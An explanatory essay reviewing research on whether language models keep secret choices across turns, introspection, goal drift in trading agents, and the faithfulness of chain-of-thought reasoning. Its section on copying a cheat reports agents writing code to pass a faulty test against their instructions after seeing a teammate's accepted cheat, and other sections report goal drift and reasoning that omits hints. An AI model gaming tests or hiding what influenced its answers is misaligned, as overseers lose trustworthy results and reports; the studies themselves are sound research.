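Each possible transcript is as likely to be produced by one player as by the other, so nobody can tell the players apart by reading one. Shanahan and colleagues used this game in 2023 to support their role-play account, according to which the model keeps many characters possible, each with a different object in mind.

A standard chat service leaves a model few places to store a secret choice. Its weights don't change during the game, and writing "panda" in a reply would reveal the answer. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) point out in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* that the stored keys and values don't help either, because the text and the weights fully determine them. A random choice that the model never wrote down would be gone by the next turn.

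Playing without having chosen a secret is harder when each answer carries more information, because the player has to check it against all the earlier ones. Kocakir and Ugurdag tested ChatGPT's voice mode as the host in Bulls and Cows, where the host scores each guess at a secret five-digit number by counting the digits in the right place and the digits that belong elsewhere in the number. In all five games, ChatGPT claimed to have chosen a number and contradicted itself by the seventh turn. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possibility. When the researchers' program guessed 73685, ChatGPT replied that two digits were right.

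A host with a real secret could also contradict itself by scoring a guess wrongly, so contradictions alone don't prove that no number existed. Scoring mistakes are an unlikely explanation here, because in four games the number ChatGPT named at the end conflicted with more than half of its answers. In the fifth game, it said it had forgotten the number. Consistent answers prove even less, since a host can give them without ever picking a number.

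### Branching the conversation

A tester can check more directly whether the model has chosen an animal by copying the conversation after each turn and asking for the secret in the copy. The original game continues without that question and answer, so the model's earlier answers are never in its context. A player who has chosen will name the same animal in every copy.

If *k* animals still fit the answers and each copy picks one of them at random, the chance that *n* copies all agree is:

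$$k \times \left(\frac{1}{k}\right)^{n} = \frac{1}{k^{\,n-1}}$$

Ten copies of a model can all name the same animal even if the model has no settled choice, because models don't pick evenly among the animals that fit. If a model names the panda 90% of the time whenever the panda fits, all ten copies will agree in about 35% of trials. If it picked evenly among three remaining animals, they would agree about once in 19,683 trials. So the tester should also start many new games from the same opening message. If the copies agreed only because the model usually names the panda, most of the new games will produce the panda too.

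At temperature 0, copies can all agree even when the model has not committed to a secret. If the panda has a probability of 34% and the other two animals have 33% each, the model will name the panda in all ten copies of the same text. Disagreement between copies taken at different turns is still informative at temperature 0, because the questions asked in between should not have changed the secret.

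The test is unfair if the service deletes the text in which the model chose. A reasoning model may write "I'll take the panda" in its chain of thought, which many services remove before the next turn. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, measured how much this matters in two games. In one, the model hosted Hangman, and in the other, it played a patient with a secret illness. After four turns, the researchers asked for the secret in one copy. In the others, they asked whether the secret was a particular candidate, using five candidates that fitted the clues, including the one the model had revealed. To pass, a model had to confirm only that one, without having given it away earlier. Each figure is the percentage of 50 games passed:

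| Model | Hangman, reasoning deleted | Hangman, reasoning kept | Patient, reasoning deleted | Patient, reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 2 | 94 | 2 | 66 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 12 | 82 | 26 | 54 |
| Qwen3 32B | 4 | 94 | 12 | 16 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12 | 98 | 14 | 82 |

In Hangman, these models nearly always stuck to a decision when they could reread it, though a tester who saw only the "deleted" columns might conclude otherwise. A short private note, rewritten every turn, worked about as well for three of the four models and took roughly a tenth of the text. Existing memory systems that store and retrieve facts from the visible conversation didn't help in Hangman, because the secret had never appeared in that conversation.

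Baldelli and colleagues also prove that a model restricted to the visible conversation cannot both leave more than one secret word possible and answer consistently with the secret. Suppose "jazz" and "buzz" both fit the clues and the user asks whether the word contains a *j*. The model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" depend only on the text, which is the same whichever word is the secret, so they can't be right in both cases. The proof assumes that either word could have been chosen. A model that always chose "jazz" would answer correctly every time, and a user who didn't know this would still have to guess. The proof therefore rules out a random private choice, but not one determined by the opening text and the weights.

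### Targets that change from turn to turn

In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four models, three of them also in a reasoning version, secretly choose one of ten numbers or one of ten named things, and had another model question them. After every turn, the researchers copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked for the chosen item's position in the list, from 0 to 9, so that the answer was a single token. They set the temperature to 0 where the service allowed it.

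The stated target changed at least once in 94% to 100% of dialogues, depending on the model and the game. GPT-4o changed its target on 43% of turns in the number game and 23% in the other game. A judge model found no contradictions in GPT-4o's answers in either game, so it played like the player who picks nothing. The reasoning versions of the models did no better overall, but their results depend on whether the text of the choice stayed in the context.

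Asking for a position instead of a name may have added some errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a different position on every turn of the number game but on only 12% of turns in the other game, possibly because it confused the numbers with their positions. Such errors can't easily explain why almost every dialogue in both games contained a change.

The targets stopped shifting when Luo and colleagues wrote the chosen target into the context. The models could therefore play the game but had lacked a record of their choice. *Lying to Win* (2026), a study of deception, keeps such a record by making the model write its selected object in a separate field at every turn. Without this record, a false answer is hard to call a lie, because the model may not have chosen an object at all.

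Training helped less. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 14B to keep its probabilities for the ten targets close to those it gave at the first question. The model then changed its target on 14% of turns, down from 37%, but it still did so at least once in 95% of dialogues. The judge also found contradictions among the yes-or-no answers in every dialogue, as it had before training.

### Whether a model can consult its earlier internal states

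Even if the text and weights determine a model's choice, that choice could still leave a trace inside the network. As the model writes "I have chosen", its activity may already favour the panda, and later tokens can attend to the keys and values stored at that point. To find out whether models use such traces, a researcher has to change the earlier activity without changing the transcript.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first released by Anthropic in 2025, Lindsey (2026) tested whether a model would say it had meant to give an answer it had not written. Lindsey asked Claude Opus 4.1 to read a sentence and say what word came to mind, but filled in its reply with an unrelated word such as "bread". When Lindsey asked in the next turn whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called the word an accident.

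Lindsey then reran the conversation and added a vector for "bread" to the network's activity while the model read the sentence, before it replied. The transcript was identical, but the model now called the word an accident less often, and sometimes made up a reason for having thought of bread. Across 50 sentence-word pairs, the vector for the inserted word had more effect than a vector for another word. Adding it after the reply, while the model read the follow-up question, had no similar effect. The model's judgement therefore depended partly on its internal state before the word appeared.

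That state may not have been an intention. A model would respond to the vector in the same way if it only checked whether anything earlier was related to bread and kept no record of what it had been about to say. Lindsey allows that the model may recompute a likely answer, look up a stored one, or do something in between. Lindsey also stresses that these abilities are highly unreliable. In a separate test, Opus 4.1 noticed and named an injected concept only about 20% of the time.

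Researchers have since found similar abilities in open models. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed a fixed first exchange, then removed the injection and asked the model about it. Only the stored keys and values could carry the information forward. With a plain question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might detect such a change, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. The same document made Llama 3.3 70B less accurate, so failing to get a report with one prompt doesn't show that the information is missing.

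A model may also notice a trace without knowing what it contains. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) report in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that large open models can detect an injected concept even when they can't reliably identify it. A player who remembered that there was a secret, but not what it was, would do badly at the animal game.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that chat models, unlike base models, largely settle on the topic of an open-ended reply before writing the first token. When the researchers started the reply on a different topic, the model's predictions became less certain. When asked, the models could also say that someone else had started their reply, but a different mechanism produced this answer, and it operated only just before they gave it. So when a model says it didn't mean to say something, it may be making a new judgement,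 much as models seem to rebuild their representation of a task shortly before each answer.

These experiments make it plausible that some unwritten information survives from one turn to the next. They don't conflict with the results of the guessing games, where the models would have needed to choose one object, keep a clear trace of it and use that trace to answer every question.

### Agents that are told their goal

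An agent's goal is usually written in its system prompt, so the agent doesn't have to remember an unwritten choice. It can still drift, meaning its actions gradually depart from the goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this in a simulated investment firm. In the hardest version, the system prompt told the agent to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in, but to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size. After that, the agent had to buy low-emission stocks and sell the polluting ones.

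All four models drifted more after a longer profit phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no drift after 64 rounds (more than 90,000 tokens). Agents tended to be worse at selling the old stocks than at buying the right new ones.

Agents might have drifted because the instruction was too far back in the conversation. To test this, Arike and colleagues replaced the whole profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift fell sharply in nearly every case, so distance explained little of it. They then kept the user's messages from the profit phase but replaced the agent's text, its tool calls and their results with a nonsense sentence. Drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. They took this as a sign that agents were continuing the pattern of their earlier turns.

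They call the evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations between this experiment and the original drift were not statistically significant. The two kinds of drift may also differ. An agent that continues a series of nonsense replies gets the worst possible score because it never trades, but it isn't pursuing profit. The experiment shows that a history of nonsense replies can stop an agent from following its instructions, but it doesn't show that a history of profitable trades does so for the same reason.

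One test has an agent continue from another agent's history, which keeps the earlier turns meaningful. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet continued from a profit phase written by GPT-4o mini, it made some purchases that went against the final goal, which it had never done after its own profit phase. GPT-4o mini drifted less after Sonnet's profit phase than after its own. Most of these differences were not statistically significant, but later work found a larger effect in newer models.

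### Drift inherited from another agent

In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues told newer agents to maximise profit in the same simulation while messages from stakeholders urged them to care about the environment. All the newer models stayed close to the goal for 30 rounds. GPT-4o mini drifted from it, and the researchers then gave its transcript to the other models as if it were their own history.

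Over the next ten rounds, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash moved further from the goal. Reasoning models drifted less, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning on, often identified the right goal but didn't fully pursue it. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 recovered consistently. When the inherited transcript included a 32-round phase with a different temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to zero drift.

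Some of this drift came from the portfolio each new agent inherited, rather than from copying. The portfolio was full of the wrong stocks, and the score counted them until the agent sold them. In the 32-round test, most models put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the old ones. This was still a failure to follow the goal, because the system prompt explicitly covered existing holdings, but it looks more like neglect than imitation. The purchases by Qwen and Gemini are better evidence that the transcript changed what the agents chose to do.

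The effect also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency department, where agents had to put insured patients first, most models recovered well from a drifting transcript. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue may be easier than managing a portfolio. The main takeover test used a single GPT-4o mini transcript, so a different transcript might have produced more or less drift.

Agents could find it just as hard to depart from their own earlier decisions. In another test, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt after 15 rounds without announcing it. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept pursuing the old goal, while the GPT and Gemini models switched. The new instruction was explicit and should have outweighed the history, though continuing wasn't entirely unreasonable, because 15 rounds of consistent decisions are some evidence of what the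 job is.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that models sometimes recognise, partly from its style, when text attributed to them was inserted by someone else. An agent that resists continuing another model's transcript may therefore still continue a similar one of its own.

### Copying a cheat or inferring permission

Agents increasingly see each other's work as well as their own. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so that every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, the rate was 94% among agents who saw that a teammate's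 cheat had been accepted.

The gap between 7% and 94% overstates the effect of the teammate, because only the agents in teams read that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests. In a later experiment, where all agents read that sentence and had the same rules, adding one accepted cheat to the record raised cheating from 44% to 96%.

Vaid considers two explanations. The record may give agents permission, or it may show them a method that works. These results from several experiments with the same model, gpt-5.6-luna, bear on the choice:

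| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record, without the sentence about acceptance | 6% |
| The sentence about acceptance, with no cheat to copy | 44% |
| A cheat labelled as accepted | 96% |
| The same cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

Copying and inferred permission probably both contribute. The agents in the second row had no cheat to copy, and seem to have inferred from one sentence that passing the tests was what counted. Permission doesn't easily explain the fourth row, where two-thirds of the agents cheated even though a penalty is a clear sign that cheating is forbidden. The copying was not word for word, at least in the first experiment, where every agent that cheated wrote its own code.

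Even where agents did infer that cheating was allowed, the inference was poor. They had been told that the system accepts whatever passes the visible tests. A successful cheat would therefore be labelled "accepted" whether or not anyone approved of it, so by Bayes' rule the label should hardly have changed the probability that cheating was allowed. The label was good evidence that cheating would work, and an agent whose only goal was to get its code accepted could reasonably act on that. But these agents' instructions gave them a different goal.

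The agents often cited the acceptance as their reason for cheating, which fits the permission account. Vaid gives more weight to the experiments that changed the labels, because written reasoning can leave out the real cause. Not every model followed the precedent. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

The influence also lasted beyond the first problem. When agents started a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated, compared with 32% of those who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so the influence depended mostly on having the full conversation. Many of the agents in the first group had themselves already cheated, so their own earlier behaviour could have influenced them as well as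 their teammate's.

A record of cheating could show agents how to cheat or suggest that cheating is allowed. A tester could separate these effects by showing agents an accepted violation of an unrelated rule, such as a limit on the length of their notes, which would not help them pass the faulty test. If cheating still increased, the agents must have inferred from the accepted violation either how strictly the rules applied or what kind of agent they were supposed to be.

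## Checking whether the written reasoning produced the answer

Many of the agents that cheated on programming problems wrote in their chain of thought that they were cheating because the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. A chain of thought is context that a model produces for itself. It can affect the answer just as a user's message can, but it may leave out whatever led the model to write it.

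Three questions about a chain of thought need separate tests: whether writing it improves the answer, whether the answer depends on its content, and whether it describes what influenced the answer. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says that the technique works, that much of the text can be removed, and that the text isn't necessarily faithful to what happens inside the model.

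Suppose the fig owner mentions that her neighbour blames drought. The model writes a paragraph about dry soil and concludes that drought is the cause. Writing the paragraph may have made the diagnosis more reliable, and changing it might change the diagnosis. But the model may have written about drought only because of the neighbour's opinion, which the paragraph never mentions.

Few researchers dispute that writing out the reasoning helps. In the simple version of ProteinWorld, for example, it brought models' probabilities close to the exact answers. Researchers disagree about the other two questions.

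### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

A researcher can test whether written reasoning reports an influence by adding one to the prompt and looking for it in the reasoning. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added biases such as a pattern in the positions of the correct answers or an answer attributed to an expert. The biases changed models' answers, but the written explanations didn't mention them. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models this way with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

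*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each hint, which always pointed to a wrong option. A hint counted as an influence only if the model switched to the hinted option.

Five of the six hints were written statements, and these five produced 29,880 answers. The model switched to the hinted option in 10,276 of them, and a judge model found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of those, or 69.7%. This acknowledgment rate excludes the other 19,604 answers, even if their reasoning mentioned the hint, because the model didn't switch to the hinted option. Dividing by all 29,880 would make a model that ignored hints look as if it were hiding their influence.

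The judge had to decide whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second method first searched for telltale phrases, such as "the professor believes", and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of models:

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to the judge | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
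| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

A chain of thought could pass the phrase search but fail the judge's test if it mentions the professor's view and then argues for the same option on other grounds. The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but often didn't make clear that his view had determined their answer.

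The wording of the hint matters too. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study and 39% in the earlier one. Young suggests the scores may differ because this study used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and because the model may have been updated. A single percentage therefore can't describe how faithful a model is in general.

Collecting only one answer without the hint also makes the measure noisy. If a model is undecided, adding any sentence could change its answer, and the new answer would sometimes match the hint by chance. Reasoning that didn't mention the hint would then be accurate, but the test would count it as unfaithful. Repeating each question with an irrelevant sentence of the same length would show how often this happens.

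People who see only the final answer are much less likely to learn that the model noticed the hint. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as suppression, but the prompt asked the models to select one option, so some may have left out the hint to keep the answer short.

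### Changing or removing steps

An honest account of an influence can still have no effect on the answer. To test for an effect, researchers interfere with the reasoning itself. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, made small random changes to the numbers in a step, then asked the model for its answer straight away. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed as well. The score for step *s* is:

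$$\text{score}(s) = \frac{1}{2}\Big(\big|\Delta_{\text{intact}}\big| + \big|\Delta_{\text{changed}}\big|\Big)$$

Each Δ is how much changing step *s* shifts the probability of the model's original answer. Suppose the change lowers that probability from 95% to 93% when the earlier steps are intact, and from 60% to 20% when they are not. The score is then (0.02 + 0.40) / 2, or 0.21. The second comparison matters because a step can contain enough information to produce the answer even when other steps make that step unnecessary.

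The paper first appeared in 2025, and a later version covers models from 2026. On a set of mathematics problems, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 60% of those by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less. Zhao and colleagues call such steps decorative. Some were self-checks that looked useful, but most were intermediate calculations.

Removing the lowest-scoring half of the reasoning steps preserved most of Nemotron3-Super-120B's accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly lowered it. The researchers also trained a smaller model on shortened reasoning. On the mathematics problems, the average length of its reasoning fell from 732 to 488 tokens, and its accuracy stayed at 88%. The paper describes this reduction as 66%, but it is one third.

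A low score doesn't prove that the model could have skipped the step while it was working. Writing an equation may leave the model's current guess unchanged but make the next steps possible, and a test that makes the model answer right after the equation would miss this. Deleting steps from a finished solution has a similar limitation, because the remaining text may contain results that the model reached by writing the deleted steps.

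In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) instead had small Qwen3 models continue from each reasoning step 50 times, and counted how many continuations reached the original answer. In one geometry problem, two self-checks looked almost equally important, but the first left the chance of reaching that answer unchanged, while the second uncovered a sign error and raised it from about 52% to 94%. Steps that clearly shifted the chance by more than ten percentage points were rare, making up around 2% of steps for the smallest model with its reasoning mode off.

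Other models were poor at finding those steps by reading. When the final answer was correct, even specially trained models fell short by far more than measurement noise would explain. They did better on wrong answers, perhaps because an obvious mistake is easier to spot.

Resampling also has a limitation, because it can miss steps that the model needs. If a model always evaluates a logical expression correctly by working through its parts, every continuation succeeds and no step changes the odds of a correct answer, although the model may need to write every step. Du and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which also weakens their suggestion that reasoning models have effectively solved many problems before they start writing. A high chance of success at the first step may only mean that the model reliably does the work that follows.

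They also combined resampling with a cue. Qwen3-1.7B judged 100 personal anecdotes in which most readers thought the author was in the wrong, and a cue in the prompt suggested the opposite. The cue raised agreement with its verdict from 37% to 95%. At least one reasoning step clearly changed the odds of the final verdict in 58% of responses without the cue and 15% with it, so the cue had usually settled the verdict before the reasoning began.

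### When the answer comes early

How much a model needs its reasoning depends on the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) stopped DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b partway through their reasoning and predicted the final answer in three ways: by reading the network's activity with a probe, by making the model answer immediately, and by asking another model whether the text so far had indicated an answer.

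On questions that mainly required recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, while the reader of the text became accurate only later. On graduate-level science questions, all three improved gradually as the reasoning went on. For DeepSeek-R1, the probe's accuracy and the reader's rose at nearly the same rate on the science questions (a difference in slope of 0.012) but at very different rates on the recall questions (0.417). For gpt-oss-120b, the slopes differed by 0.227 on the science questions and 0.435 on the recall questions, so its text lagged behind its internal state even on the harder questions.

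Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when it continues after the model has become confident but doesn't show that confidence. Stopping the reasoning once the probe was confident cut token use by up to 80% on recall questions and 30% on the science questions, with similar accuracy. Some of the extra text could still have been useful checking, as when a person who is fairly sure of an answer goes over it again.

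Written reasoning can also have too much influence. Many individual steps may be dispensable, but the conclusion they leave in the context can decide the answer, even against the evidence. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) tested Qwen3-14B on questions where the context included a chain of thought that no longer matched the evidence. The model followed the old reasoning in 72.2% of cases and the evidence in 14.1%. Instructing it to check the reasoning against the evidence did not help. When it reasoned from scratch, it followed the evidence 86.6% of the time.

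### Dots instead of words

A more extreme test replaces the reasoning with filler, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 50. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues found that dots did not help the commercial models they tested. In 2024, Pfau and colleagues showed that small networks could learn to use filler with special training. Greenblatt later found that filler helps some large commercial models without such training. With 300 counting tokens, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions that link three facts rose from 18% to 34%.

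In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) repeated the test on open models so that they could examine the models' internals. They put filler between the question and the answer. With filler, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 54% to about 72% when it had to recall one number and add another to it, and from 31% to 61% on systems of equations. When it had to recall two numbers and add them, accuracy rose only from 21% to 24%. Dots and ordered sequences of numbers or letters worked about equally well, but scrambled sequences helped less. Filler placed before the question didn't help, because the model processes that filler without access to the question.

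Each dot gives the network another position where it can process the question. On the addition problems, Brauer and colleagues could read the first recalled number from activity at the early dots, the second from activity at later dots, and the sum from activity just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both numbers were usually present in the activity but the sum was missing.

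To check that the model used this information, the researchers ran pairs of questions that differed only in the fact the model had to recall, and moved the stored keys and values for the dots from one question to the other. With 100 dots, the model then gave the other question's answer 13% of the time. More often, that answer became much more probable without becoming the model's answer.

These results show that a model can do useful intermediate work without putting it into words, as it does when it plans a rhyme. They don't show that ordinary reasoning is filler, because they compare dots with no reasoning at all. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that filler can't match a written chain of thought. In that study, filler didn't help Qwen3-235B with arithmetic, and some lists of words reduced Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on multiplication from about 90%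 to almost zero.

### Long histories and shorter reasoning

Earlier text in a conversation can also change how much reasoning a model writes. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, gave models the same problems alone, after long passages of Shakespeare, and after an unrelated problem in an earlier turn. On olympiad mathematics, the models wrote between about 9,000 and 30,000 tokens of reasoning per problem when it stood alone. The table gives their accuracy, with the change in average reasoning length in brackets:

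| Model | Problem alone | After Shakespeare | After an unrelated problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% (43% shorter) | 67.0% (40% shorter) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% (32% shorter) | 71.0% (19% shorter) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% (51% shorter) | 69.3% (18% shorter) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% (14% shorter) | 82.5% (6% shorter) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% (21% shorter) | 72.8% (3% longer) |

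Reasoning became shorter in every case except for Kimi after an unrelated problem. Gemini's reasoning shortened the most, by 74% on science questions after an earlier turn, yet its accuracy fell by less than one point, so shorter reasoning sometimes just saves effort. In a closer study of two models on the mathematics problems, most of the lost accuracy was on medium and hard problems.

The models mainly cut back on checking. In Qwen3-32B's reasoning, the part before the first candidate answer was 12% shorter after Shakespeare, while the part after it was 36% shorter. The reasoning barely mentioned the plays, apart from brief remarks that they were irrelevant.

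Rodionov and colleagues then kept the reasoning fixed and changed only the text before it. They removed the last 64 tokens from nearly finished chains of thought and had the model write 64 more. The model ended its reasoning in 21% of cases when the problem stood alone and in 46% when 16,000 irrelevant tokens came first. It also used words such as "wait" and "but" less often after the irrelevant text. This is good evidence that the extra context suppressed checking, rather than leading the model to solutions that needed less checking.

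Adding "Wait, let's check everything again" raised Gemma's accuracy from 67.0% to 68.3% with Shakespeare's plays still in the context, and to 71.8% when the researchers removed the plays before it continued. A model that reasons badly late in a conversation may therefore be checking its work less, even if nothing in the history misled it. Testers comparing its reasoning early and late in a conversation should record the length of the reasoning as well as the answer.

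### Apple's puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, makes the best-known argument that written reasoning fails on hard problems. It tested reasoning models on four puzzles that could be made gradually harder. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

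Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on puzzles of medium difficulty, but the accuracy of both fell to almost zero beyond a certain puzzle size. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write less, though they were well below their output limit. Giving them the algorithm didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked a general ability to solve such problems.

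Lawsen objected in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that some River Crossing puzzles in the test had no solution, and *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) confirmed this. The Apple team replied that models failed even with three pairs of people, a version that needs only 11 moves. Most of that result therefore holds without the impossible puzzles.

Another objection, that models ran out of space for long lists of moves, can't explain failures with eight discs. At ten tokens a move, eight discs need about 2,550 tokens, and a limit of 64,000 tokens allows 12 discs but not 13. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models stop before they have to. But the Apple team found that models typically made a wrong move about 40 moves into the eight-disc puzzle.

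Small errors can produce a sudden collapse without any change in ability. If a model wrote each token correctly 99.9% of the time and one mistake spoiled the solution, its chances would be:

| Discs | Moves | Tokens | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | under 0.01% |

A constant error rate doesn't explain why models write less as puzzles get harder, or why Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten discs but failed before move 50 with twelve.

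When Lawsen asked for a program that would print the moves for 15 discs, several models wrote a correct one in a small number of trials. The program is famous enough that they could have recalled it, so this shows that they had the method but not that they could work through the moves themselves, as the Apple team had asked them to do.

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) tested models on randomly generated logical formulas, so they could not rely on recall. The models had to find the next term from data and were given the correct earlier terms, so errors could not accumulate. Each further term required them to account for more earlier ones. As the formulas grew, small models failed first and frontier models later, but models that could write and run code largely avoided the collapse. The data contained everything the models needed,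 so the difficulty was carrying out a long calculation as text.

### Kambhampati and Bubeck

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, thinks researchers have misunderstood what the intermediate text does. He told Quanta Magazine that his working hypothesis is that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. On this view, the text fills the context with material that makes a good answer more likely. His lab found that replacing a model's correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant text didn't reduce its performance on a formal task.

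Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, replied in the same article that Apple's results were wrong. He attributed them to a quirk of training in models that are now obsolete, and said models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. Koplow and colleagues found failures in frontier models in 2026, which is some evidence against a broad version of his claim, but they used a different task, so Bubeck may still be right about Apple's puzzles.

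Bubeck and Kambhampati are partly answering different questions. Bubeck is defending what the models can do, and Kambhampati accepts that they produce impressive results. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) grants that intermediate tokens improve performance but objects to treating them as a readable account of how the model reached its answer. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) adds that the tokens can have an interpretable meaning but don't have to. Better scores from newer models wouldn't refute either claim.

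Experiments on open models support much of this caution, but they also suggest that the words matter. Qwen3-14B usually followed the conclusion of its old reasoning even when the evidence contradicted it, and changing the numbers in some steps changed other models' answers. Kambhampati and colleagues also argue that an "aha" doesn't reveal a sudden change of mind, because the model has no lasting internal state and only the added word is new. But Boppana and colleagues found that realisations and changes of direction appeared almost exclusively in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction. The shifts didn't consistently coincide with these words, so an "aha" is better evidence of uncertainty somewhere in the response than of a discovery at that point.

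Outside researchers can't run most of these tests on the leading commercial models, because their developers keep the raw reasoning private. Bubeck said that OpenAI had released the chain of thought behind one of its mathematical proofs, but according to Quanta Magazine, the released text was a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model.

### What a new proof shows

That proof, from May 2026, solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question about how many pairs of points in a plane can be one unit apart. Koplow and colleagues also mention a reported OpenAI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, has confirmed some of the new AI proofs. A model can't have copied a proof that didn't exist yet, and a long argument in which every step follows is very unlikely to come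 from only imitating the style of mathematics.

This fits Kambhampati's account if "retrieval" includes combining familiar steps in new ways. He suggests that models stitch steps together into a plausible result that someone can then verify. But if the combinations regularly solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve, the process has much of the competence people usually call reasoning. How much of that competence belongs to the model alone depends on how it found the proof. If software rejects thousands of failed attempts, part of the competence comes from the software. Bubeck said that the unit distance proof came from the model's own reasoning, without Lean.

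A proof can be new and valid even if the chain of thought before it was not a faithful report of how the model found it. Lean checks only the finished proof. The model might have got the main idea from a remark in the prompt that its reasoning never mentions, and the proof would still be valid. Mathematicians can accept it because the proof contains everything they need to judge it. The fig owner has no such proof of her diagnosis. If the model writes that the dry soil changed its diagnosis, a tester still has to remove the soil report and see whether the diagnosis changes.
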